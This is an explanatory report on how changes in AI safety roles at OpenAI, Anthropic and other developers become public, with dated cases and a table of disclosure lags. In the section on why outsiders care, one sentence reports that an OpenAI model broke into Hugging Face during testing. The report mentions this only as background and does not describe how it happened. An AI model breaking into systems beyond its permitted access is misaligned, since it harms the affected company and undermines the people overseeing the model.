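# Public disclosure and outside tracking of changes in who holds AI safety roles

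## Which posts count as AI safety roles, and how a change can become public

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Many have published rules for handling the risk that a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The rules assign certain decisions to specific people. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves certain decisions to train or release a model, and OpenAI created the post of Head of Preparedness to lead its work on severe risks. People move in and out of these jobs, and companies occasionally merge a job into another or drop it. The public has learned of such changes from company blogs, LinkedIn, leaked memos and newspapers, sometimes weeks after they happened.

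### What a safety framework is, and why it needs people

A safety framework is a published document that explains how an AI developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published its first in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are descriptions of abilities a model might gain that would make severe harm more likely. All twelve contain some provision for accountability, meaning internal or external oversight to hold the company to its own rules.

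OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) provides one example of the roles people have in safety decisions. Staff test a new model's capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. A staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group, uses the results to judge whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability. For a model at the High level, staff also write a report on the planned safeguards, and the committee judges whether these reduce the risk enough for release. At the Critical level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. The committee sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision. A board committee can then review that decision.

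Test scores do not settle these questions by themselves. The High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, and somebody has to decide what is meaningful. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI thought its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company ran further tests before concluding, in its *Path to Astra* of 1 September, that the model had reached that level. Anthropic's framework fixes less beforehand, so even more depends on the judgement of the people who apply it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out the kind of argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety, but Anthropic concedes there that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

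One developer can have more than one such document. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to address California's AI law and the EU's code for general-purpose models, but kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also addresses California's statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. Anyone looking up the duties of a post may therefore have to read more than one document.

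### Four kinds of safety post

From here on, "safety post" means a position or committee seat with assigned duties for assessing, limiting or overseeing catastrophic risks, and the role-holder is the person who occupies it at a given time. The definition depends on duties rather than title, so an engineer who spends one afternoon a week on a review committee holds a safety post, while a famous safety researcher with no assigned duties under a framework does not. Changes in posts are also distinct from changes in headcount. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people who had worked there on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 were left. Departures on that scale could in principle leave every safety post filled.

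**The officer in charge of the framework.** Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the clearest case. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to "maintain the position" and lists six duties:

- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions on developing or deploying models
- checking major contracts against the policy
- overseeing how the company carries the policy out, including whether it has enough resources
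- receiving reports of possible violations
- making judgement calls on what the policy means

The company does not name the holder there.

**The head of a safety team** runs the staff who do the testing and research. OpenAI's Head of Preparedness is an example, though the company's Preparedness Framework is a poor guide to what the job involves. In the 2023 trial version, OpenAI made a Preparedness team responsible for doing the technical work, maintaining the framework, and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. In the decision-making appendix of the 2025 version, OpenAI mentions a "safety organization leader" but assigns no duties to a Head of Preparedness by title. Outsiders have to learn the duties of the post from other sources, such as the company's job listing.

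OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an internal review committee of staff from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its advice can range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership appoints members to renewable one-year terms and also appoints the chair, a role it expects to rotate. Leadership can also make decisions without the group. Turnover is routine by design, so outsiders can infer less from a new member than from a new Responsible Scaling Officer. The appendix that sets out these rules does not list the members.

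OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees the people who make the decisions. The committee can review decisions and demand reports from management, and it is responsible for approving the company's integrated safety and security framework. The full board can reverse a decision. Membership matters because it determines how independent the committee is from the people it oversees. Sam Altman, the chief executive, originally sat on the committee but had left it by September 2024, as Lovely reported in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025).

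The effect of a vacancy depends on the post. A committee can usually continue with one member missing. But if a framework requires a named officer to approve a release and that post is vacant, either the release waits or someone else approves it, and an outsider would want to know which.

### What counts as a personnel change

A personnel change is an appointment, departure, reassignment, interim appointment or vacancy in a safety post, or the merger or abolition of the post itself. Several of these can happen on the same day. The disclosure lag is the number of days between a change taking effect and the first public report of it.

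An invented case illustrates the difference between replacing a person and abolishing a post. Suppose a developer named Larkspur has a published framework under which a Model Risk Officer must approve every release and report to the board twice a year. On 1 March the officer, Ines, resigns, and her deputy Tom takes over that afternoon. Tom may be stricter or laxer than Ines, but he has the same duties to approve releases and report to the board, so everything in the framework is still true.

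Suppose Ines resigns on 1 March and Larkspur abolishes her post. The head of biology takes over the biological tests, the head of security takes the cyber tests, and the product chief approves releases. Larkspur may run the same tests as before, but nobody is responsible for reviewing all the results together or reporting to the board, and the person who approves releases also has a launch date to meet. The framework on Larkspur's website will also be wrong until somebody revises it.

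If a newspaper reports on 22 March that Larkspur's risk officer has left, the disclosure lag is 21 days in both versions, and the headline fits both. Real cases can be just as ambiguous. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that in both accounts senior staff in separate areas now had charge of biological and cyber risks. The accounts differed on whether a team still existed.

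### Why outsiders want to know

Outsiders want this information for three main reasons. First, they want to know who is accountable. Until its August 2026 denial, OpenAI had not publicly named the executive to whom its preparedness work reported, according to Constantin. Second, they want to check whether anyone holds a post that a company has promised to keep, which they cannot learn from the text of a framework. Third, they want to see whether a policy change followed a personnel change, which requires dates for both. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, less than three weeks after the disputed break-up of the team. The timing does not show that the break-up caused the rewrite, which Constantin traced to Astra's capabilities and to an incident in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing.

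### The channels

A **company announcement** is the best evidence of who holds a post, because the company fills the post. In October 2024 Anthropic named Jared Kaplan as Responsible Scaling Officer, succeeding Sam McCandlish, in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. It said Kaplan "will serve" in the role, which leaves his start date unclear. Some announcements mention role-holders only in passing. When OpenAI set up its board committee in May 2024, it identified Aleksander Madry as Head of Preparedness and Lilian Weng as Head of Safety Systems. This is good evidence that they held those posts in May 2024, but not that they still held them in June. Companies also choose what to announce. In August 2026 OpenAI published a blog post about its change of revenue chief, while news of its head of ethics leaving came from the Financial Times, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior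 execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

An **executive's social media post** has an exact timestamp and an identifiable author, but it tends to be short and is often written for purposes other than keeping a record. In late December 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI was looking for a new Head of Preparedness. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* covered the search and the job listing. The post showed that OpenAI wanted to fill the job, but not how long it had been empty or who had been doing the work in the meantime.

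Comparing a **revised framework** with the previous version can reveal that a company has created a post, dropped it or changed its duties, but rarely reveals a change in who holds it. A dated changelog shows when the framework changed. Anthropic commits to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to logging the differences. Its changelog entry for October 2024 records that the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties expanded, but omits Kaplan replacing McCandlish in the post, which the company announced that same month.

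A **professional profile**, usually on LinkedIn, gives the role-holder's own description of their title and often the month they started. The employer does not vouch for it, and the role-holder may update it late. In spring 2025, a LinkedIn post revealed that OpenAI's Head of Preparedness had moved to other work about three weeks earlier, and Lovely then obtained an explanation from a spokesperson. A profile can therefore give the first sign of a change, and sometimes its date, but seldom a reliable account of what happened to the role.

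A **leaked memo** can reveal what a company tells its staff but not the public, including who reports to whom. In July 2026 Wired reported on a memo in which OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told employees about a reorganisation. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) recounted that the head of safety systems was leaving, an interim head was taking over, and a new post combined research and safety. However, readers normally see only the passages a reporter chooses to quote, and a memo describes management's plans, which may not be carried out.

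Reporters sometimes have no document to quote. Platformer's February 2026 article *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* placed that event "in recent weeks". Such a phrase gives a range of possible dates, so any disclosure lag calculated from it is also a range.

A **resignation letter** or public farewell is the only one of these channels that regularly gives reasons. When Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, he accused the company of letting safety give way to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). These statements give only one side's account, and people who leave often do not know who, if anyone, will succeed them. Some may also have signed agreements not to criticise their former employer, although Anthropic promises not to use such agreements to stop staff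 from raising safety concerns in public.

A **regulatory filing** carries a date and a legal penalty for false statements, so it deserves more trust than a blog post. But a company reports only the events and posts that the form covers, and stock-market forms mainly cover directors and a handful of top executives, who may not include the head of a safety team. Some filings are also confidential until the company makes them public. By July 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to The Next Web.

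## How changes in OpenAI's safety roles became known

Since May 2024, OpenAI has had three Heads of Preparedness, and the post was vacant for about ten months. The company has also changed its head of safety systems twice and lost the only person it has publicly named as chair of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI announced some of the appointments, but most of the departures and reassignments became known through reporters or the people involved.

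### Which role-holders OpenAI names

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was still current on 1 September 2026, when the company used it to classify its Astra model. The framework's appendix on decision-making makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for overseeing the framework "in partnership with the safety organization leader". The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs, and coordinates with the company's leadership when a severe risk develops too fast for the normal process. The decision-making chain runs from this group through the chief executive to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It does not include a Head of Preparedness or name any individual.

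OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document of May 2026, lists the Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems among the officers who may propose updates to it, along with the general counsel, the chief information security officer and a few others. It gives the officers' titles but not their names. The section on who is responsible for managing risk assigns responsibility to companies, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance with California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the EU code. For further detail, the framework refers readers to the decision-making appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which also gives no names.

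Outside observers have to collect the names of people in safety roles from announcements and press statements. OpenAI discloses the most about its board. In September 2024 it announced that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the Safety and Security Committee. In September 2026 it announced that Paul Christiano was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten the people who build them. He was also to join the committee, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal. The portal describes the committee as having the final say on releases, a stronger role than in OpenAI's own framework, under which management decides and the board may reverse the decision.

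OpenAI is less consistent in how it discloses staff roles. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced one Head of Preparedness in a social media post. A spokesperson identified the chair of the Safety Advisory Group to a journalist who had asked about something else, and the company identified its head of safety in another press statement during a dispute with a newspaper.

### Mądry's reassignment and the other changes of 2024

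Aleksander Mądry was Head of Preparedness when OpenAI set up its board committee in May 2024. In July the company moved him to work on AI reasoning without announcing it publicly, just days before a group of US senators wrote to Altman about safety at the company. The technology publication The Information revealed the move, as Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete, recounted the following spring. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety-focused role with any real power.

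The public accounts give only the month of the reassignment, so the disclosure lag is unknown. The accounts also differ on who took over. The Information reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded Mądry and that Tejal Patwardhan, a 2020 Harvard graduate, managed the team from day to day. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), Candela and Lilian Weng, then a senior safety executive, oversaw the work. These accounts could both be true if Weng supervised Candela, but OpenAI published nothing that would settle the question.

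OpenAI had identified Weng as Head of Safety Systems in May 2024, and she left the company in November. The Next Web reported that Johannes Heidecke succeeded her sometime in 2024. It also put his tenure at two years when he left in July 2026, which would mean he took over in the summer of 2024, well before Weng left. The two-year figure may be rounded, but either way, Weng's departure date doesn't reliably show when Heidecke started.

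Several other safety leaders left OpenAI in 2024, and their departures were easier to notice than Mądry's move to another role within the company. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team, left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. John Schulman, who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August. Miles Brundage, the senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned in October with a public statement that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for it, and OpenAI dispersed his team. Leike and Brundage wanted to explain why they had left. A person who stays at the company has less reason to make a public statement, and possibly less freedom to be candid.

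The published list of the board committee's members was out of date within a year. The original members in May 2024 included Altman, Mądry, Weng, Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By April 2025, Obsolete found, only Knight and Pachocki remained at OpenAI in the same or similar roles. OpenAI had disclosed Altman's departure from the committee when it announced Kolter's appointment, but a spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked why he left.

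### Candela's move in spring 2025

Candela held the post for about eight months. On 14 April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become "an intern" three weeks earlier, on a team working on healthcare applications of AI. The move therefore took place around 24 March, a disclosure lag of roughly 21 days. He had gone back to writing code after years in management, and his profile now described him as the former Head of Preparedness. His cheerful post was about returning to hands-on work, and readers had to infer that the top position in OpenAI's catastrophic-risk work was vacant.

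An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the framework and would probably keep some connection with preparedness. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI had recently restructured its safety organisation. It had brought "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", and several teams now shared the preparedness work, including teams for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. OpenAI published the new framework at around noon on 15 April, shortly after Obsolete had contacted it for comment.

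In the same conversation, the spokesperson disclosed a second personnel change, which had gone unreported for longer than Candela's. Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, was chair of the Safety Advisory Group. The spokesperson said she had led the group for two months, which puts the start at about mid-February. By then, the spokesperson said, she was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including judgements about which safeguards were necessary. The change therefore went unreported for about two months, though the post had more formal authority than Candela's. Without Lovely's question, it might have gone unreported for much longer, since the framework OpenAI published that day does not name the chair.

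It is also unclear whom Agarwal replaced. OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in its trial framework of December 2023, more than a year before her two months in the role began. Either someone else chaired the group before her, or the role worked differently.

Staff may not have known much more than outsiders. A former employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so compartmentalised that it was hard to tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

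### Ten months without a Head of Preparedness

On 27 December 2025, Altman posted on X that OpenAI was hiring a Head of Preparedness, and on 3 February 2026 he announced that he had found one. By then, no one had held the title for about ten months, counting from Candela's move. Whether the post was vacant during that time depends on what OpenAI did with it in spring 2025.

There is a good case against calling the absence of a Head of Preparedness a vacancy. According to OpenAI, it had reassigned the duties of the post before or soon after Candela left, giving the technical work to several teams and the decisions about safeguards to Agarwal's group. From 15 April the framework assigned nothing to a Head of Preparedness, so no model release had to wait for one, and nobody had to sign in their place. If this is right, OpenAI abolished the post in spring 2025 and created a new one under the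 old title at the end of the year.

The job listing makes that account harder to accept in full. According to SiliconANGLE, the new head would lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework from within the Safety Systems organisation. The work included building threat models, running capability tests, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions on its release. The role therefore combined work the spokesperson had described as spread across several teams with some of the judgements attributed to Agarwal. OpenAI evidently wanted one person to coordinate this work and was willing to pay for it. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) gave the salary in the listing as $555,000 a year plus equity. OpenAI could have tried a structure without the post, disliked it and gone back, but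 it never announced that it had abolished the post, and SiliconANGLE described it as lacking a "dedicated permanent head" since Candela's move.

The evidence supports the claim that OpenAI had no Head of Preparedness for ten months, but not that nobody did the work. There is no sign of who was responsible for the technical programme as a whole during those months. Agarwal is the most likely candidate, but OpenAI described her role as governance. The three weeks before 15 April are the closest to a period when nobody was responsible, because the 2023 trial framework was still in force and assigned the technical work to a dedicated Preparedness team, whose head had just left.

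By December, press accounts had begun to leave out parts of this history. Rogelberg named Mądry as the previous head and omitted Candela, so a reader with only that account would think the gap began in mid-2024 and lasted about a year and a half. SiliconANGLE included Candela but said he moved from preparedness to lead recruiting, a job he must have taken after his internship.

Altman chose Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro warned in his own post of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from the technology. This is the best-documented change in the role's history, with a named person, an exact title and a dated statement by the chief executive. The announcement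 date may not be the day he started, so the lag between his start and its disclosure can only be estimated at roughly zero.

Around the same time, OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which Altman had announced in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission. Platformer reported that OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, had become "chief futurist". The team had no public duties under the Preparedness Framework, so Achiam's move probably does not meet the definition of a personnel change in a safety post. As with Mądry's move, it became known through a journalist with inside information.

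### The reorganisation of July 2026

Wired's report on the leaked memo, published on a Friday in July 2026, named the people whose roles changed in OpenAI's merger of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving. Mia Glaese would move from vice president of research and head of alignment to the new post of vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams there, would become interim head of safety systems and report to Glaese.

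Heidecke told colleagues he was leaving the same week the news broke, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on Wired's. The public therefore learned of his exit within days of his colleagues, and perhaps before he had left. OpenAI deserves little credit for this, since the news came from a leak, though Mark Chen, the chief research officer, did give Wired a statement on the record. He thanked Heidecke and said that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about them.

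According to The Next Web, critics of the merger argue that a safety team inside a research organisation has less independence and less leverage to delay a product. Chen argues that safety staff who join only at the end act as a checkpoint and have little chance to shape the model. The argument also bears on the EU code for general-purpose models, which expects developers to assign responsibility for managing risk across their organisation. For someone tracking posts, the more immediate difficulty is that reports conflict on what happened to Heidecke's post. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* described an executive in charge of both research and safety as replacing the role, which would mean the post was abolished. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor, which would mean the post survived one level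 below Glaese. Jain's interim title fits The Next Web's version better.

Agarwal left OpenAI in the same month, and her departure drew little notice. Axios mentioned it in one sentence in August, near the end of an article about executives leaving before the company's planned stock-market listing. Axios described her as a former leader of AI safety teams and did not connect her with the Safety Advisory Group. If that was the first public report, it came between a few days and several weeks after she left.

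One earlier article may refer to Agarwal's departure. On 9 July, Chang (2026) reported in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that OpenAI had said one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. The date would fit Agarwal, but Heidecke and Achiam were also leaving that month. Because the description could fit more than one of the three, the article cannot safely be used to date her exit.

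It is also unclear whether Agarwal's departure left the group without a chair. She started in about February 2025, so her first one-year term would have ended in February 2026. OpenAI may have reappointed her, or someone else may have been chairing the group for five months by the time she left.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The disputed Financial Times report on the break-up of the Preparedness team appeared in mid-August and dated the break-up to the end of July. An incident monitor run by the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, dates the news to 16 August, about 16 days later (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)). Many outlets repeated the story within a day, including Engadget (Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026)). They all relied on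 the Financial Times report, so the repeated coverage doesn't make it more reliable.

In OpenAI's denial on 18 August, a spokesperson told The Next Web that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety". Constantin added that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report, and acknowledged that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own report.

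In July, Jain was interim head of safety systems. The spokesperson now described Jain as head of safety. OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent and broadened it, or the spokesperson may have been speaking loosely. OpenAI made no announcement with the change of wording.

In its statement, OpenAI denied a claim about the team but did not address what had happened to Scandinaro's post. In July, Engadget had noted that OpenAI still had a Head of Preparedness. According to press accounts of the August story, Scandinaro was turning to the implications of AI that can improve itself. If those accounts were right, he was hired to run the whole preparedness programme but was now concentrating on one of the three areas the spokesperson listed, with other people in charge of the other two. That would be a reassignment even if he kept his title and OpenAI is correct that the team still exists.

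### The dismissals and Robinson's resignation

OpenAI was quicker to explain itself in October 2026, though it still did not announce the news first. On 1 October The Wall Street Journal, citing sources, reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026), published that evening. OpenAI gave the Journal a statement accusing the three of "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". The Journal's first version did not name the researchers. It later identified them, citing anonymous sources, as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026)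 from Bot Mutiny, a minor site useful here mainly for the order of events.

The researchers then accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety. By 9 October the company was publicly defending the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Someone who read that coverage first could easily conclude that OpenAI had announced the firings itself, eight days late.

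No public record shows that any of the three held a seat or an assigned duty under the Preparedness Framework, so their dismissals may not count as changes in safety roles. OpenAI gave a general reason for dismissing these researchers, who were little known outside the field, though at first it did not say what information they had allegedly shared or with whom. By contrast, it made no public announcement when it replaced Mądry as head of its work on catastrophic risk. This is probably because the dismissals involved an accusation that the company had to defend, possibly in court, while a reassignment puts it under no such pressure.

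David Robinson has a stronger claim to have held a safety post. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI promises in its framework to publish its test results and the reasons for its decisions on major releases, and these reports are the natural place to do so. Robinson announced his departure on 3 October in an essay in The Atlantic. Constantin summarised his argument that AI laboratories should operate with the discipline of nuclear plants in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to strengthen its safety and security practices.

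His essay made the resignation unusually well known, but its date is unclear. The only indication comes from *OpenAI Safety Head David Robinson Resigns* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik cited media reports that he had resigned "last week". Sputnik published the article on a Saturday, so the phrase could mean any day from 21 September to 2 October, a lag of one to 12 days. His exact position is also slightly uncertain. Sputnik called him head of the safety systems transparency team, while Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), carrying a Bloomberg story, wrote that he "previously led" transparency work, which might refer to the job he had just quit or to one he had left earlier. OpenAI has not publicly named a successor.

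### Who holds the posts now

As of early December 2026, no public source shows who chairs the Safety Advisory Group. The last chair OpenAI named, Agarwal, has left the company. The names of the group's other members have never been public.

Jain is the most recent named head of safety systems, based on the July memo and the August statement. No public source shows whether OpenAI completed its search for a permanent head. Scandinaro is the most recent named Head of Preparedness, though there are doubts, described earlier, about what the job now involves. Kolter was still leading the board committee in September, when Christiano joined.

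The July merger also made it unclear who the Preparedness Framework's "safety organization leader" is. Before July, the term most naturally referred to Heidecke. It could now mean Jain, whom OpenAI calls its head of safety, or Glaese, to whom Jain reports and whose title also includes safety. OpenAI has not publicly said which.

| Change | Took effect | First public source | OpenAI's statement | Disclosure lag |
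|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry moved from Head of Preparedness to AI reasoning; Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over | July 2024 | The Information | No public announcement | Unknown |
| Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems | Between May and the end of 2024 | Not established | Not established | Unknown |
| Zico Kolter became chair of the board committee; Sam Altman left it | By September 2024 | OpenAI | Announced; declined to comment on Altman's exit | Unknown for Altman; none apparent for Kolter |
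| Sandhini Agarwal began leading the Safety Advisory Group | About mid-February 2025 | Obsolete, 15 April 2025 | Spokesperson named her when asked about Candela | About two months |
| Candela left the post of Head of Preparedness | About 24 March 2025 | His LinkedIn post, 14 April 2025 | Several teams share the work; governance sits with the Safety Advisory Group | About 21 days |
| Dylan Scandinaro became Head of Preparedness, after a search made public on 27 December 2025 | Start date unknown | Altman on X, 3 February 2026 | Altman's post | Roughly zero |
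| Heidecke's exit; Saachi Jain became interim head; Mia Glaese took charge of research and safety | July 2026 | Wired, from a memo | Mark Chen defended the merger | A few days at most |
| Agarwal left OpenAI | July 2026 | Axios, August 2026 | None found | Days to several weeks |
| OpenAI divided preparedness work among senior staff; closure of the team disputed | End of July 2026 | Financial Times, mid-August 2026 | Denied disbanding the team; named Jain as head of safety | About 16 days |
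| Paul Christiano joined the board and its safety committee | September 2026 | OpenAI, 9 September 2026 | Announced | None apparent |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | By 1 October 2026 | The Wall Street Journal, 1 October 2026 | Accused them of breaking information policies | Unknown |
| David Robinson resigned | 21 September to 2 October 2026 | His essay in The Atlantic and press reports, 3 October 2026 | Said it keeps strengthening its safety practices | One to 12 days |

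## How changes became known at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic announced its only publicly known change of Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, when Jared Kaplan took over the post. The company has not promised to announce the next change, and no known statement from 2026 confirms that Kaplan still holds the post. Several people who left Anthropic's safety teams in 2026 announced their own departures. Google DeepMind has publicly named the leaders of its safety councils, while Amazon assigns safety duties to certain executives by title. xAI, Meta and Microsoft describe their decision-makers in more general terms, so it is hard to tell whether a particular departure has changed who holds a safety post.

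### The Responsible Scaling Officer

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and it kept the commitment through version 2.2, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The first known holder was Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. When Kaplan replaced him, the company wrote that McCandlish had held the role "over the last year", so he probably started around when the policy first appeared.

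Near the end of *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a long post about new capability thresholds and safeguards, Anthropic said that Jared Kaplan was succeeding Sam McCandlish as its Responsible Scaling Officer. Both co-founders held the role alongside another senior job, Kaplan as chief science officer and McCandlish as chief technology officer, and McCandlish kept his other job after the handover. Without the announcement, outsiders would have had little to notice, since nobody had left the company and neither man's main title had changed. Aleksander Mądry's move at OpenAI was hard to spot for a similar reason.

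In the same post, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling, who would coordinate the many teams needed to carry out the policy. This would also be a safety role, but it is unclear who, if anyone, filled it. The role does not appear in the governance section of the current policy.

That policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on 2 December. In it, Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" responsible for implementing the policy.

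Anthropic has promised to publish changes to the wording of its policy, but not changes of officer, so it could replace Kaplan, tell only its staff, and still comply. It is less clear whether Anthropic could leave the post vacant. It has promised to "maintain the position", which could mean keeping the job filled or only keeping it in existence. The reference to a designated member of staff favours the first reading, but the company sets no deadline for filling the post and does not say who would act in the meantime.

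Neither the changelog inside the policy nor the update log on the policy's web page mentions Kaplan's appointment. The web page's entries from October 2024 to May 2026 cover new versions, risk reports and progress on safety goals. Anthropic also did not use more recent opportunities to name the officer. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and when Anthropic (2026) explained the first, a complete rewrite, it did not mention the officer.

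Anthropic's employees presumably know who holds the post, since the officer is one of the people they can report violations of the policy to. The company had around 3,000 employees, according to a profile of its organisation, last updated in May 2026, by Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. A name that so many people need to know can hardly be sensitive, and publishing it would have very little downside for Anthropic.

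An outside review might also reveal a vacancy. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has kept the policy's main procedural commitments, which arguably include maintaining the post. The clause requiring this review does not require Anthropic to publish the result. Even a published review might confirm that the post was filled but not name the holder.

The best guess is that Kaplan is still the officer, because Anthropic announced the last change voluntarily and there is no report of another. But the lack of a report is weak evidence, because the expectation that Anthropic would announce a change rests on a single precedent from more than two years ago, when the company had a major policy revision to announce anyway.

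### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He announced his resignation in a letter to colleagues and then published the letter on X, as *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reported the next day. His departure took effect on 9 February, the day he posted the letter, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. The disclosure lag was therefore zero days. The date he told the company he intended to leave is not public.

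The letter was two pages long, with footnotes. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one, and that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what mattered most. He planned to study poetry. The reason he gave for leaving was general, and he did not allege that Anthropic had broken a particular safety commitment.

Anthropic's announcement named Kaplan as the new officer and described what his predecessor would do next, but did not give the exact day of the handover. The public learned the day Sharma left and some of his reasons from his letter and the coverage of it, but not who would lead the team after him.

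Press descriptions of Sharma's job also varied. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* introduced him as a senior safety researcher, so someone who read only that article might not realise that a team had lost its leader. The governance section of Anthropic's policy assigns no duties to a head of safeguards research, so the policy doesn't settle how much the post matters. The job still fits the definition of a safety post if the team's assigned work included limiting catastrophic misuse, as its name suggests.

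That same week, Tech Brew recounted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January. Her exit took about a month to become public, while Sharma's was public immediately. Beiermeister was accused of sexual discrimination, which she denies, and someone facing such an accusation has obvious reasons not to publicise a dismissal.

### Other departures from Anthropic's safety teams

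Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. Benton explained why about two weeks later in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). Benton had planned to write about the decision later, but did so that week because another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned publicly.

The number of views a departure post receives is a poor guide to whether responsibility for a safety decision has passed to someone else. Coxon's resignation post received more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Sharma's had received roughly one million in its first 48 hours, and Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI had received 6.1 million. Sharma and Leike both led safety teams, but there is no public sign that Coxon or Benton held a safety role in the sense used here.

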